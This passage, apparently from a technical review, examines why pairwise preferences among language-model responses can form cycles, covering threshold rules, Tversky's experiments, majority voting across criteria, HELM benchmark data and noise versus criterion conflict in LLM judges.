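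A rule can be called linear and still produce cycles. Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues (2021), in *Preference learning along multiple criteria*, write the weighted average as P(w) = Σ_j w_j P^j, where P^j holds the win probabilities on criterion j. This formula is linear in the probabilities, but transitivity requires a rule that is linear in the scores. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) gives an example of a cycle with three people instead of criteria, in which each option beats the next with probability 2/3, as with Condorcet's three voters.

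That figure is also the most such an average can reach in a cycle of three. Logistic win probabilities match those from drawing a complete ranking at random, with suitable odds for each ranking. No ranking can contain all three steps of the cycle, so the three probabilities add up to at most 2. Adding criteria or changing their weights does not raise this limit.

Averaging the scores first is safe only if the scores stay fixed or vary in the same way for every response. Makhijani and Ugander (2018), in *Social Choice Random Utility Models of Intransitive Pairwise Comparisons*, illustrate the exception with Efron's dice, four dice with unusual faces:

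- A has four 4s and two 0s.
- B has six 3s.
- C has two 6s and four 2s.
- D has three 5s and three 1s.

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D and D beats A, each with probability 2/3. A pointwise judge that scored both responses afresh for every comparison could cycle in the same way if the noise in its scores had a different shape for different responses. That noise could cause a cycle even with only one criterion.

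Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, used averaged probabilities to describe cycles in the choices of seven language models. Their statistical model draws one of several hidden rankings, then chooses between two items by the Bradley–Terry formula or sometimes by a coin toss. They fitted it to comparisons of jokes, moral dilemmas, city populations and the half-lives of isotopes. Several rankings often predicted new choices better than one. In one cycle from the moral dilemmas, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

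The hidden rankings don't have to correspond to criteria. Fitting one model's answers about city populations took the equivalent of nearly five rankings, although only one ranking of cities by population is correct. Those rankings more likely reflect patchy knowledge than conflicting values. The fit shows that an average of consistent rankings can describe the model's choices, but it doesn't show how the model makes them.

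### Threshold rules and strict priority

A developer who wants correctness to come first, but doesn't want trivial differences to decide, might write "prefer the more correct response unless the two are close in correctness, in which case prefer the shorter one". Suppose "close" means that their correctness scores differ by at most 5 points.

| Response | Correctness | Length in words |
|---|---|---|
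| A | 90 | 300 |
| B | 87 | 200 |
| C | 84 | 100 |

A and B are 3 points apart in correctness, so the judge prefers B, the shorter response. B and C are also 3 points apart, so the judge prefers C, which is shorter still. But A and C are 6 points apart, so the judge goes by correctness and prefers A, which completes a cycle with only two criteria and one threshold.

Tversky called this kind of rule a lexicographic semiorder. Manzini and Mariotti (2009), in *Choice by lexicographic semiorders*, describe the general form, in which the chooser goes through the criteria in a fixed order and stops at the first one on which the options differ by more than a threshold. The rule for correctness and length fits the additive-difference frame if correctness counts for 0 when the gap is 5 or less and for 2 when it is larger, while length always counts for 1. Closeness is not transitive, since A is close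 to B and B is close to C, but A is not close to C.

Strict priority sets the threshold to zero. The judge prefers the more correct response however small the difference, and considers length only when the correctness scores are equal. This works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same, so it is transitive. It ranks the three responses A, B, C.

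Strict priority is also an additive-difference rule. With three criteria, a response earns 4 points for leading on the highest-priority criterion, 2 for the second and 1 for the third, however small the lead. The functions that convert differences into points are not linear, yet the rule never cycles. This is consistent with Tversky's theorem, which covers only continuous functions, because these functions jump at zero.

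The threshold is meant to keep measurement error from deciding a comparison. Tversky's example was an employer who cares most about intelligence but ignores differences of up to 3 IQ points because the test scores are not perfectly reliable. A judge's correctness scores are also unreliable, so strict priority may let a meaningless one-point difference decide. A developer could instead round correctness to five-point bands and apply strict priority to the bands. This removes the cycles, but a response with 90 points would then always beat one with 89, while 85 and 89 would count as equal on correctness.

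Small concessions can add up under a threshold rule. Tversky described a buyer who starts with a basic car for $2,089 and adds power steering, a radio and power brakes, because each seems worth its small extra cost. After several more such steps the price is $2,593, and the buyer would rather have the basic car than pay $504 for all the extras. A training method that keeps the winner of each comparison could similarly move towards shorter and less correct responses. Each step would lower correctness by only a few points, but the original response would win a direct comparison with the final one.

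A rule can also combine thresholds with counting. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on six metrics, including accuracy, running time and output length. A metric counted in favor of a model only if that model was better by more than a small tolerance. Even with near-ties ignored in this way, at least one set of three metrics produced a cycle in 51 of the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice test.

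### Tversky's experiments

Tversky also tested whether people follow threshold rules. In his first experiment, participants chose between gambles that paid a prize with some probability and otherwise nothing.

| Gamble | Chance of winning | Prize | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 7/24 | $5.00 | $1.46 |
| b | 8/24 | $4.75 | $1.58 |
| c | 9/24 | $4.50 | $1.69 |
| d | 10/24 | $4.25 | $1.77 |
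| e | 11/24 | $4.00 | $1.83 |

The cards showed the prize as a number but the chance of winning only as a shaded sector of a disc, which made small differences in probability hard to judge. Tversky expected some people to choose the gamble with the larger prize when two gambles were next to each other in the table, and the one with the better chance of winning when they were far apart.

He tested 18 Harvard students and kept the 8 whose first choices roughly followed this pattern. They returned for five weekly sessions and chose between each pair 20 times in total. Six of the eight had cyclic preferences, meaning that the options they chose most often in each pair formed a cycle, and the departure from transitivity was statistically significant for five. One student chose a over b 75% of the time, b over c 85%, c over d 80% and d over e 85%, but e over a 85%. Another explained that he took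 the higher prize when the difference was small and the higher probability when it was big. Asked whether this could lead to intransitive choices, he said he did not think so, but was not sure.

The spacing of the options affected the result. Of 36 other students, 13 showed the pattern on the original gambles, but only 6 did when the steps in probability were twice as large, and 8 when the steps in the prize were smaller.

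In a second experiment, students chose between college applicants with scores for intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skill. Tversky selected 15 of 36 students and tailored the applicants' scores to each student's apparent threshold. Of all sets of three applicants, 30.7% produced a cycle. The best-fitting transitive preferences predicted 19.9%, and the threshold rule predicted 30.2%. None of the students had noticed that their choices were intransitive, and a few firmly denied that they could be.

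These results are weak evidence of how common such cycles are, because Tversky chose both the people and the options to produce them. Their interpretation is also disputed. Birnbaum and Gutierrez (2007) note in *Testing for intransitivity of preferences predicted by a lexicographic semi-order* that Tversky's statistical analysis remained controversial. *Transitivity of preferences* (2011) reconsidered his data along with more than 20 other studies of people and animals, and concluded that unambiguous evidence of intransitive individuals was lacking. Experiments by Birnbaum (2010) found that very few people showed the cycles that one such threshold rule predicts, and that most people combined the attributes instead.

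One difficulty is that repeated choices mix the preferences a person had at different times. If someone switches between consistent rankings, their overall choice probabilities can cycle even though no single ranking does. Every ranking disagrees with at least one of the five steps from a through e and back to a, so such a person's five frequencies could add up to at most 4 in the long run. The frequencies of the student above add up to 4.10, but with 20 choices for each pair, chance could easily account for the excess.

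Whether people naturally use threshold rules matters less for a language model, because a developer can write such a rule into the prompt. A judge that follows the rule exactly will cycle on responses like the three above.

### Weights that change with the pair

A weighted sum is safe only if the weights stay the same from one comparison to the next. Suppose instead that the judge prefers A to B when

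Σ_k w_k(A, B) · (u_k(A) − u_k(B)) > 0,

where the weights depend on which two responses it is comparing. *Models for Paired Comparison Data* (2012), a review of statistical models, gives this as a situation in which choices can be systematically intransitive: the objects have several aspects, and different aspects prevail in different comparisons.

An extreme case is a judge that considers only the largest difference. If the scores for correctness, concision and style are A = (10, 3, 6), B = (6, 9, 3) and C = (3, 6, 9), the judge prefers B to A for concision, C to B for style and A to C for correctness, which completes a cycle.

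Much smaller changes in the weights can produce a cycle when the responses are close overall. With equal weights, A beats B. B beats C if the judge lowers the weight of style from 0.33 to 0.32 for that comparison and gives the other two criteria 0.34 each. C beats A if the judge lowers the weight of correctness to 0.28 and gives the other two 0.36 each. A language model that has to choose the weights itself could easily vary them by this much from one prompt to the next.

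Capping gaps is a special case of using weights that depend on the pair. Even if the judge's stated weights are constant, a cap of 1 gives a gap of 7 the same effect as an uncapped gap of 7 with a weight of 1/7, and a gap of 3 the same effect as an uncapped gap of 3 with a weight of 1/3.

In *Back to Blackwell*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues remark that combining checklist scores with weights generated by a language model can lead to intransitivity. However, the method they discuss combines the weights and item scores into one reward for each response. If the weights for a prompt and the scores of each response stay fixed, preferences based on these rewards cannot cycle. They could cycle only if the language model produced new weights or scores for each comparison.

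Changing the weight of the whole comparison has a different effect from changing the weights of individual criteria. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, studies human raters who have a single underlying reward R in mind but pay more attention to some pairs than to others. The logarithm of the odds that a rater prefers A to B is

ℓ(A, B) = η(A, B) + β(A, B) · (R(A) − R(B)),

where β measures attention and η stands for influences such as the order of the responses. If β is the same for every pair and η is zero, attention only rescales the reward. If β varies, there is generally no single reward that reproduces the probabilities exactly. Such a reward exists only if the log-odds add up to zero around every loop of comparisons.

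As long as η is zero and β is positive, most raters still prefer the better response in each pair, so the preferences do not form a cycle. But a reward model can rank the responses wrongly. In Xing's example, A is better than B, B is better than C, and raters pay the most attention when comparing B with C. In Xing's numerical check, about 60% prefer A to B, 60% prefer A to C and 88% prefer B to C. The Bradley–Terry model ranks B first because B's large win over C raises its average.

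Xing also found log-odds that did not add up to zero in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two chatbots' answers. The discrepancy was larger than sampling noise. No single reward can represent those votes exactly, but this does not by itself show that the majority preferences form cycles.

### The Majority Vote model

Since one score per option cannot represent a cycle, Makhijani and Ugander proposed a model that gives each option three hidden attributes. In every comparison it adds independent noise to the gap on each attribute, and the option that comes out ahead on at least two of the three wins. If p₁, p₂ and p₃ are the probabilities of being ahead on each attribute, the probability of winning is

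p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃.

In this model all three attributes vote in each comparison, so the result differs from an average of their probabilities. With the scores A = (10, 3, 6), B = (6, 9, 3) and C = (3, 6, 9) and logistic noise, B beats C with probability 0.91, whereas the average is 0.64. Makhijani and Ugander proved that three attributes can produce cycles of any length in which every step has a probability as close to 1 as desired, so the 2/3 limit for cycles of three does not apply to this model. Like averages, independent random scores such as those of Efron's dice do have a limit, which is about 0.62 for three options and rises towards 3/4 as the number of options grows.

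With three attributes, the model can also match any set of win probabilities among three options as closely as desired, though not among five or more. This flexibility makes the model harder to fit. Makhijani and Ugander showed that any model of this general kind that allows cycles has a non-concave likelihood, so a fitting algorithm may stop at a solution that is not the best one. In their tests, though, fitting each model five times gave nearly the same result each time.

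The Majority Vote model was compared with two other models that allow cycles, using data from seven elections, ratings of 100 jokes and matches between 35 characters in the video game *Super Street Fighter IV*. For the jokes, the Majority Vote model's prediction error was 32% lower than the best competing model's. For the other data, the models differed little.

Cycles were rare in most of these data. Only 90 of the 161,700 sets of three jokes formed one, so the better predictions for jokes cannot be mainly due to cycles. Cycles were more common among the video game characters, where 476 of 6,545 sets formed one. Makhijani and Ugander suggest that competitors usually have similar levels of skill in different respects because they benefit from working on their weaknesses. When an option that is better on one attribute tends to be better on the others, the attributes rank the options similarly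 and are unlikely to produce a cycle.

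## How often majorities of criteria cycle

To estimate how often cycles occur, voting theorists usually start by assuming that the rankings of responses under different criteria are independent and that every ranking is equally likely. They call this assumption an impartial culture. Real criteria rarely satisfy it, but the resulting estimate is a useful benchmark.

### Random rankings

There are six ways to rank three responses, so three criteria can rank them in 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 ways. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A only when the criteria have the same rankings as Condorcet's three voters (ABC, BCA and CAB). There are six ways to assign these rankings to the three criteria, and six more for the cycle in the opposite direction. If all 216 combinations are equally likely, the chance of a cycle is 12/216, or 1 in 18 (5.6%).

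With more criteria the chance rises slightly, to 6.9% for five and 7.5% for seven, and it approaches a limit of about 8.8%. To find the limit, consider the margins by which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. With many criteria, these margins roughly follow a joint normal distribution. A random ranking agrees with exactly one of "A over B" and "B over C" two thirds of the time, and with both or neither one third of the time, so the two margins have a correlation of 1/3 − 2/3 = −1/3. The same holds for the other two pairs of margins. The standard formula for three such variables gives the chance that all three have the same sign, which means a cycle in one direction or the other:

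1/4 − (3/2π) · arcsin(1/3) ≈ 0.088.

*An Analysis of Random Elections with Large Numbers of Voters* (Harrison-Trainor, 2020) credits Guilbaud with first computing this limit, in 1952. The limit is much lower than the 25% rate for a judge that tosses a coin for each pair. That rate is 25% because three comparisons have eight possible patterns of winners, and two of them are cycles. The limit is lower because a criterion that ranks A above B is also more likely to rank A above C, which makes consistent patterns more likely.

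The next table, based on figures collected by Harrison-Trainor, gives the chance that no response beats all the others. This chance grows faster with the number of responses than with the number of criteria.

| Criteria | 3 responses | 4 responses | 5 responses | 6 responses | 8 responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 11.1% | 16.0% | 20.2% | 27.1% |
| 5 | 6.9% | 13.9% | 20.0% | 25.1% | 33.4% |
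| 7 | 7.5% | 15.0% | 21.5% | 27.1% | 35.9% |
| Limit | 8.8% | 17.5% | 25.1% | 31.5% | 41.5% |

Cycles are more common than these figures suggest, because a set of responses can have a Condorcet winner and still contain a cycle among the others. *Beyond Arrow* reports that with three random criteria, 32% of sets of five responses and 86% of sets of nine contain at least one cycle. Eight responses include 56 sets of three, so a training method that compares eight responses per prompt would encounter about three cycles per prompt on average.

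As the number of responses grows, at least one cycle becomes almost certain. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves this by splitting the responses into separate groups of three. Each group has the same chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others, so the chance that no group forms one shrinks towards zero. The chance that a Condorcet winner exists also shrinks towards zero, but more slowly. For three criteria and a large number n of responses, Sauermann's *On the probability of a Condorcet winner* (2022) puts this chance at about 2.78/√n, which is less than one in ten for 1,000 responses.

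Sauermann proved that a Condorcet winner is least likely when each criterion draws its ranking at random from the rotations of a single ranking, rather than from all possible rankings, as some voting theorists had thought. With three criteria and three responses, a cycle then occurs whenever the criteria draw three different rotations, which has a probability of 6/27, or 22%. As more criteria are added, a cycle becomes nearly certain. Real criteria can therefore cycle more or less often than the random-ranking benchmark, and how they depart from it matters more than how many there are.

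### What makes cycles rarer

The benchmark doesn't account for some responses being better overall than others. If each of three criteria has an even chance of following a shared order of quality, and otherwise ranks three responses at random, the chance of a cycle falls from 1 in 18 to 1 in 36. Large differences in quality may explain why *Measurement Risk in Supervised Financial NLP* (2026) found no cycles when it compared four language models on several metrics. One model, Claude, beat the other three. But a single set of four models is weak evidence, because random rankings would usually produce no cycle either.

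Near-duplicate criteria also prevent cycles. If two of three equally weighted criteria always rank the responses the same way, they win every comparison, and the majority relation is their shared ranking. Common criteria can come close to this. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a dataset of responses rated by human annotators, helpfulness has a correlation of 0.94 with correctness but only 0.06 with verbosity. A judge that counted these three criteria equally would rarely produce cycles, but verbosity would rarely affect the outcome because the rubric would in effect count one quality twice.

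Criteria can also disagree strongly without producing a cycle if their disagreement has the right structure. The best-known structure is single-peakedness, which the economist Duncan Black described in 1948. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each voter has a favourite point and likes options less the further they lie from it in either direction.

Length can provide such a line. Suppose three responses to the same question have 50, 200 and 600 words.

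| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concision | 50 words | 200 words | 600 words |
| Completeness | 600 words | 200 words | 50 words |
| Readability | 200 words | 50 words | 600 words |

Concision and completeness rank the responses in opposite orders, yet the majority ranks them consistently as 200 words, then 50, then 600, because no criterion puts the middle-length response last. If the 50-word response beat the 200-word one, every criterion that preferred it would have to rank the 600-word response last, so the 50-word response would also beat the 600-word one. By the same argument, if the 600-word response beat the 200-word one, it would also beat the 50-word one. Any response that beats the middle-length one therefore beats both of its rivals, so there can be no cycle.

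Giving each criterion a single favourite point rules out cycles only when the responses vary along one line. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in their survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, point out that preferences with a single peak in two or more dimensions can still form cycles. Cycles are therefore possible if the responses differ both in length and in how technical they are.

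Another structure is group separability, which requires that any set of options can be split into two groups such that every voter ranks one group entirely above the other. Voters may differ on which group comes first. Suppose a judge compares two answers and a refusal. A safety criterion may rank the refusal above both answers, while helpfulness and completeness rank it below both. No criterion puts the refusal in the middle, so any criterion that prefers it to one answer also prefers it to the other. A cycle would require the refusal to beat one answer and lose to the other, which is impossible however the criteria rank the two answers.

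### What makes cycles more common

Cycles are more likely when the criteria disagree, but only up to a point. When three criteria produce a cycle among three responses, any two of the criteria agree on exactly one of the three pairs of responses. Two random rankings agree on one and a half pairs on average. A cycle therefore requires each of the three criteria to disagree with the other two somewhat more than it would by chance.

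If two of three criteria rank the responses in exactly opposite orders, the majority preference cannot cycle. Suppose thoroughness ranks the responses A, B, C and brevity ranks them C, B, A. The two cancel out in every comparison, so a third criterion, such as correctness, decides all three and the majority ranking matches its own. A cycle requires thoroughness and brevity to agree on at least one pair. C might be padded, for instance, and so be both longer and less thorough than B. If thoroughness still ranks the responses A, B, C, while brevity ranks them B, C, A and correctness ranks them C, A, B, then a majority of the criteria favors A over B, B over C, and C over A.

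Removing weak responses should also make cycles a larger share of what remains. A response is dominated if another is better on every criterion, and a majority cycle of three never contains such a pair. If the first of three criteria ranks the responses A, B, C, the other two can rank them in 36 ways. Of these, 17 leave no response dominated, and 2 of the 17 produce a cycle. The share with a cycle therefore rises from 2 in 36 (5.6%) to 2 in 17 (11.8%), because filtering discards only comparisons that were bound to be consistent.

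This calculation is for random rankings, and no one seems to have measured the effect on real responses. The effect also matters less for long rubrics, because few responses are dominated when there are many criteria. *What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (2021) counted undominated solutions in random sets of ten on artificial optimisation problems. About 30% were undominated with two objectives, 50% with three and more than 90% with six or more.

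The same difficulty arises in optimisation algorithms. When hardly any candidate is dominated, an algorithm needs another way to rank them, and one proposal was to prefer whichever of two candidates is better on more objectives. Corne and Knowles (2007), in *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation*, give an example with six objectives in which four undominated candidates form a cycle under this rule. They expected such cycles to be common when there are many objectives, which would leave the algorithm with few distinctions between candidates.

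### Language models compared on several metrics

*Beyond Arrow* provides the most detailed data, taken from the published results of HELM, a framework that records several metrics for each language model it tests. The alternatives are whole models, and the criteria are metrics such as accuracy and running time. No judge rated individual responses for style or helpfulness.

The results cover 23 models and the 57 subjects of MMLU. In one subject, Formal Logic, three metrics produce a cycle. They are accuracy, where higher is better, and running time and output length, where shorter is better.

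| Metric | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | GPT-4 (0.65) | Qwen1.5 (0.49) | GPT-3.5 (0.40) |
| Time in seconds | Qwen1.5 (0.32) | GPT-3.5 (0.41) | GPT-4 (0.49) |
| Length in bytes | GPT-3.5 (1.00) | GPT-4 (1.17) | Qwen1.5 (2.00) |

GPT-4 beats Qwen1.5 on accuracy and length, Qwen1.5 beats GPT-3.5 on accuracy and time, and GPT-3.5 beats GPT-4 on time and length.

To see how common this is, the study combined 83 sets of three to nine models with every selection of three to six metrics from a list of six. Of these sets, 23 were chosen to resemble typical comparisons and 60 were drawn at random. Four of the six metrics measure accuracy and differ only in how strictly an answer has to match the correct one. The other two are running time and output length. Over the 57 subjects this gives 198,702 profiles, each made up of the chosen metrics' rankings of the chosen models on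 one subject. The study ranked models with equal scores alphabetically; breaking ties at random made little difference overall.

The majority relation was transitive in 93.65% of the profiles, compared with 66.64% for random rankings of the same sizes. The other 6.35% includes both cycles and some patterns of ties that the study also counted as failures, such as when A ties with B and B ties with C but A beats C. Two models can tie when there are four or six metrics. Profiles with exactly three metrics have no ties, and about 3.9% of them contained a cycle.

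Even that figure depends heavily on the choice of metrics, as the results for sets of three metrics show.

| Metrics | Single-peaked | Group-separable | Transitive majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy metrics | 99.98% | 99.77% | 100.00% |
| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 82.39% | 88.33% | 99.94% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 39.79% | 53.61% | 80.84% |

In the middle row, two near-identical accuracy metrics outvote the efficiency metric almost every time. Sixteen of the 20 possible sets of three metrics include at least two accuracy metrics, so the low overall rate mostly reflects agreement between those metrics. Only the last row has three metrics that measure different things, and 19% of its profiles contained a cycle, close to the rate of about 18% that random rankings would produce with the same mix of set sizes.

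Some of these cycles may be due to measurement error. The study took profiles that had a transitive majority and recalculated accuracy, time and length on random resamples of the test questions. On average, the majority became cyclic in 5.6% of the resamples.

The last row also shows that a majority can be transitive without either structure, as it was for many profiles that were neither single-peaked nor group-separable. But either structure can explain why the majority is transitive when the metrics disagree. In Human Aging, GPT-4-1106-Preview ranks first on accuracy, GPT-3.5 on time and GPT-4-0613 on length. The three models can be placed on a line with GPT-4-0613 in the middle, and it beats each of the others by two metrics to one.

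*Beyond Arrow* repeated the test on two collections of results for conventional machine-learning classifiers. OpenML compares seven classifiers on accuracy, training time and prediction time. PMLB compares six on accuracy and two kinds of robustness. The last column of the next table gives the share of random profiles with the same number of alternatives that would have a Condorcet winner.

| Benchmark | Profiles | Transitive majority | Condorcet winner | Winner if random |
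|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU (accuracy, time, length) | 4,731 | 81% | 84% | 89% |
| PMLB | 63 | 81% | 95% | 80% |
| OpenML | 80 | 50% | 76% | 76% |

On OpenML, 40 of the 80 datasets had a transitive majority. Another 21 had a cycle but still had a classifier that beat all the others, and the remaining 19 had no winner. PMLB, which compares related qualities such as accuracy and robustness, had a winner far more often than random rankings would produce. A winner was no more common than under random rankings on OpenML and HELM, where criteria such as accuracy and speed often conflict. This difference fits the earlier reasoning. The HELM profiles overlap heavily because they reuse the same models and similar subjects, so the small gap between 84% and 89% deserves little weight.

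The much higher figure given earlier from *Beyond Arrow*, cycles in 51 of the 57 subjects, counts every subject in which a search found at least one cycle. The search used a different list of six metrics. Six metrics form 20 sets of three and 22 models form 1,540, so each subject had up to about 30,800 combinations to check. Even if only one combination in 10,000 formed a cycle, a subject with that many would contain about three cycles on average. The figure shows that a search across many models and metrics will usually find a cycle, but it is weak evidence of how likely a particular comparison of three models on three metrics is to be cyclic.

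Decision methods that do more than count criteria can also fail a test of transitivity. Cabral, Giarda and colleagues (2025), in *Closing a 17-Year Gap*, reproduced 27 published examples of multi-criteria decision analysis, a family of methods for ranking options in areas such as finance and health care. When they applied each method to two options at a time, the results were inconsistent in four of the 27 examples (14.8%). Many such methods rescale scores according to which options are present, so the same option can receive different scores in different pairs. This failure rate is therefore not comparable with the rates for majority counting.

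### Responses rated on several criteria

For a language model that judges responses, the most relevant figure would be how often responses to the same prompt form a cycle when rated separately on criteria such as helpfulness and correctness. The HelpSteer2 dataset has only two responses to each prompt, too few for a cycle. The UltraFeedback dataset has ratings of four responses to each prompt on instruction-following, honesty, truthfulness and helpfulness, but no one seems to have published how often majorities of these criteria cycle.

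*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) test whether a preference model can learn cycles, using "cyclic" data selected from UltraFeedback. Each preference in these cycles rests on a different criterion. A might beat B on honesty, B beat C on truthfulness, and C beat A on helpfulness. This is a much weaker condition than a majority cycle, because in each pair the other criteria may all favor the other response. Neither paper reports how many prompts it searched to find these cycles.

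One example in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* shows the difference. It gives ratings for three responses to a question about the history of an arts centre in Mississippi.

| Response | Instruction-following | Honesty | Truthfulness | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 5 | 4 | 3 | 5 |

The paper presents these responses as a cycle in which A beats B for accuracy, B beats C because it discusses the right institution, and C beats A because it is thorough. But C wins if we count the ratings on all four criteria. It beats B by three criteria to one, and it beats A by two to one with a tie on truthfulness. A and B draw at two each. A judge could still cycle here by choosing a different reason for each pair, but not by counting all four criteria.

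Human comparisons of driving styles are a further hint that conflicting criteria can leave a clear favourite. Bhatia and colleagues asked 50 people to compare five simulated driving policies on five criteria, including speed, predictability and risk of collision, and to say which they would rather ride with. Speed and caution conflict, but the overall preferences formed an approximate order with one policy at the top. That policy also won under all nine sets of weights that the researchers applied to the separate criteria. However, five random criteria would produce a Condorcet winner among five options about 80% of the time, so this one result cannot show that real criteria cycle less often than random ones.

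## Telling conflict between criteria from noise in the judge

Suppose a judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. The three verdicts do not show why. The judge may be weighing criteria that conflict, as with the three answers about the Moon. It may see little difference between the responses and pick winners almost at random. Or it may favour whichever response the developer showed first in each pair.

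Combining criteria that are each transitive can produce a conflict cycle, while noise cycles come from random error or sensitivity to order. Better measurement removes noise cycles but not conflict cycles.

### What each cause predicts

A developer can look for the cause of a cycle by repeating the comparisons, swapping the order of the two responses, and asking the judge about one criterion at a time.

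| Cause | Repeating the comparisons | Swapping the order | Judging one criterion alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conflict between criteria | The cycle stays | The cycle stays | The cycle disappears |
| Random error | The cycle comes and goes | The cycle comes and goes | Cycles still occur when responses are close on that criterion |
| Sensitivity to order | The cycle stays if the order does | Some pairs change winner | Cycles can still occur |

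Random error produces cycles at a predictable rate. Suppose the judge has a settled ranking, A over B over C, but each verdict has a probability e of contradicting it. A cycle appears if the judge errs only on A against C, which has probability e(1 − e)². It also appears if the judge errs on both other pairs and gets A against C right, which has probability e²(1 − e). The total probability of a cycle is e(1 − e).

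When e is one half, the judge is choosing at random, and the formula gives the benchmark of one quarter. An error rate of 5% gives cycles in 4.75% of triples, so a judge with a cycle rate of a few per cent may have no conflict among its criteria. Judges usually make fewer mistakes on pairs that are far apart, which lowers the rate. If a judge were wrong 20% of the time on A against B and on B against C, but never on A against C, 4% of its triples would cycle.

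Sensitivity to order can produce a cycle that repeats every time. A judge that always picks the first response will produce a cycle if the developer shows A before B, B before C and C before A. Swapping the order within all three pairs produces a cycle in the opposite direction. A developer who only checks whether a cycle appears both times would wrongly conclude that order made no difference. Checking whether each pair keeps its winner would reveal the effect. The same judge would never cycle if the developer always showed the responses in alphabetical order.

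Repeating a comparison can fail to reveal noise in the judge. Developers often run judges at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model give almost the same output each time. The judge then repeats an arbitrary choice between two similar responses as reliably as a well-founded one. To expose the arbitrary choice, the developer has to vary something that should not affect the verdict, such as the wording of the prompt or the labels on the responses.

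### Two judges on AlpacaEval

The measurements in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* come from AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions with answers from many language models. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo compared the answers two at a time. The researchers showed each pair in both orders, ran each order twice, and averaged the probability that the judge gave to one model's answer. They counted an average between 0.475 and 0.525 as a tie.

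The next table gives the percentage of instructions with non-transitive verdicts, with and without this band for ties.

| Models compared | GPT-4-Turbo, ties | GPT-4-Turbo, no ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, no ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B) | 3.98 | 0.25 | 21.37 | 1.12 |
| One strong, two similar (GPT-4o, Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet) | 5.96 | 1.24 | 22.48 | 0.25 |
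| Two similar, one weak (Yi-34B, Qwen1.5-72B, Mistral-7B) | 3.98 | 0.99 | 22.86 | 1.86 |
| All similar (Qwen1.5-72B, Claude 3 Sonnet, GPT-4) | 8.45 | 2.86 | 20.87 | 1.99 |

With ties included, GPT-4-Turbo's non-transitivity rate rises from 3.98% to 8.45% as the models become more similar. But few of the patterns counted are cycles, and most involve ties, such as A tying with B and B with C while A beats C. The one-quarter benchmark does not apply to these figures, because a judge that picked a win, a loss or a tie at random for each pair would produce a non-transitive pattern 52% of the time (14 of the 27 possible patterns).

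Without the band, any average above one half counts as a win, and the rates for GPT-4-Turbo fall to between 0.25% and 2.86% (2 to 23 of the 805 instructions), far below the coin-toss rate. The rate is still highest when all three models are similar, but either noise or conflict between criteria could explain this. Random errors are more likely when responses are similar. A response that is better on every criterion would also prevent a conflict cycle, and similar responses are less likely to include one.

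GPT-3.5-Turbo's cycle rate falls even further, from more than 20% to less than 2%. On over 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed with the order of the answers. Averaging the two orders then gave a probability close to one half, which the researchers counted as a tie. They suspect that other fixed biases, such as a bias towards longer answers, decided the remaining preferences. A judge that always picks the longer answer never cycles, so a low cycle rate does not prove good judgement.

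GPT-4-Turbo's preferences among 20 models contained no cycle when averaged over all instructions. When each comparison used only a single call, with the responses in random order, a cycle appeared: Qwen1.5-72B beat Yi-34B, Yi-34B beat Claude 3 Opus, and Claude 3 Opus beat Qwen1.5-72B. Noise probably caused this cycle, since it appeared only with the cruder measurement.

### What is left after swapping the order

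The researchers concluded that order effects only partly explained the non-transitive verdicts. They attributed the rest to the judge's "latent comparison criteria", which they thought could produce a rock-paper-scissors pattern among similar answers. Their evidence was that GPT-4-Turbo still gave some non-transitive verdicts on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its three preferences.

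For the three most similar models, 217 of the 805 instructions passed this check, and only one of those was non-transitive, so the rate is about 0.5% once order effects are removed. The other 588 instructions account for 67 non-transitive cases with the tie band and 22 without it.

Chance could easily produce one case. A judge that chose at random each time would pick the same winner in both orders for half of all pairs, and would do so for all three pairs in one eighth of triples. A quarter of those triples would be cycles, or 1 in 32 of all triples. If GPT-4-Turbo had in effect chosen at random on just 32 of the 805 instructions, we would expect one cycle to pass the check.

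The researchers also tried five other prompts, some of which added a checklist or asked for reasoning. The number of non-transitive cases that passed the check ranged from 0 to 10, with the high of 10 of 181 coming from a prompt that combined reasoning, a checklist and permission to declare ties. The cases that remain are therefore not always negligible, but these counts don't link them to particular criteria.

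The counts don't rule out conflict either. When criteria favor different responses, the two responses may come out almost equal overall, and the judge's choice may then depend on their order. The check discards those comparisons, so it may remove cycles caused by conflict along with the noise.

Measurements from late 2026 show similar results for judges of summaries. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) kept only the triples in which every verdict stayed the same when the order of the summaries was swapped. Four of its eight sets of results contained no cycles, and none of the eight had a cycle rate above 1.7%. The verdicts that changed with the order tended to favour one position, and the layout of the prompt determined which one.

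Reviews of earlier work also connect cycles with difficult comparisons. According to *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026), order effects and intransitivity both concentrate on pairs of similar quality. *Can LLMs Rank?* (2026) describes intransitivity as common and worse in weaker judges. Noise easily explains both patterns. Conflict between criteria does not, on its own, obviously explain why weaker judges produce more cycles, unless they also weigh the criteria less consistently.

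### Cycles within a single criterion

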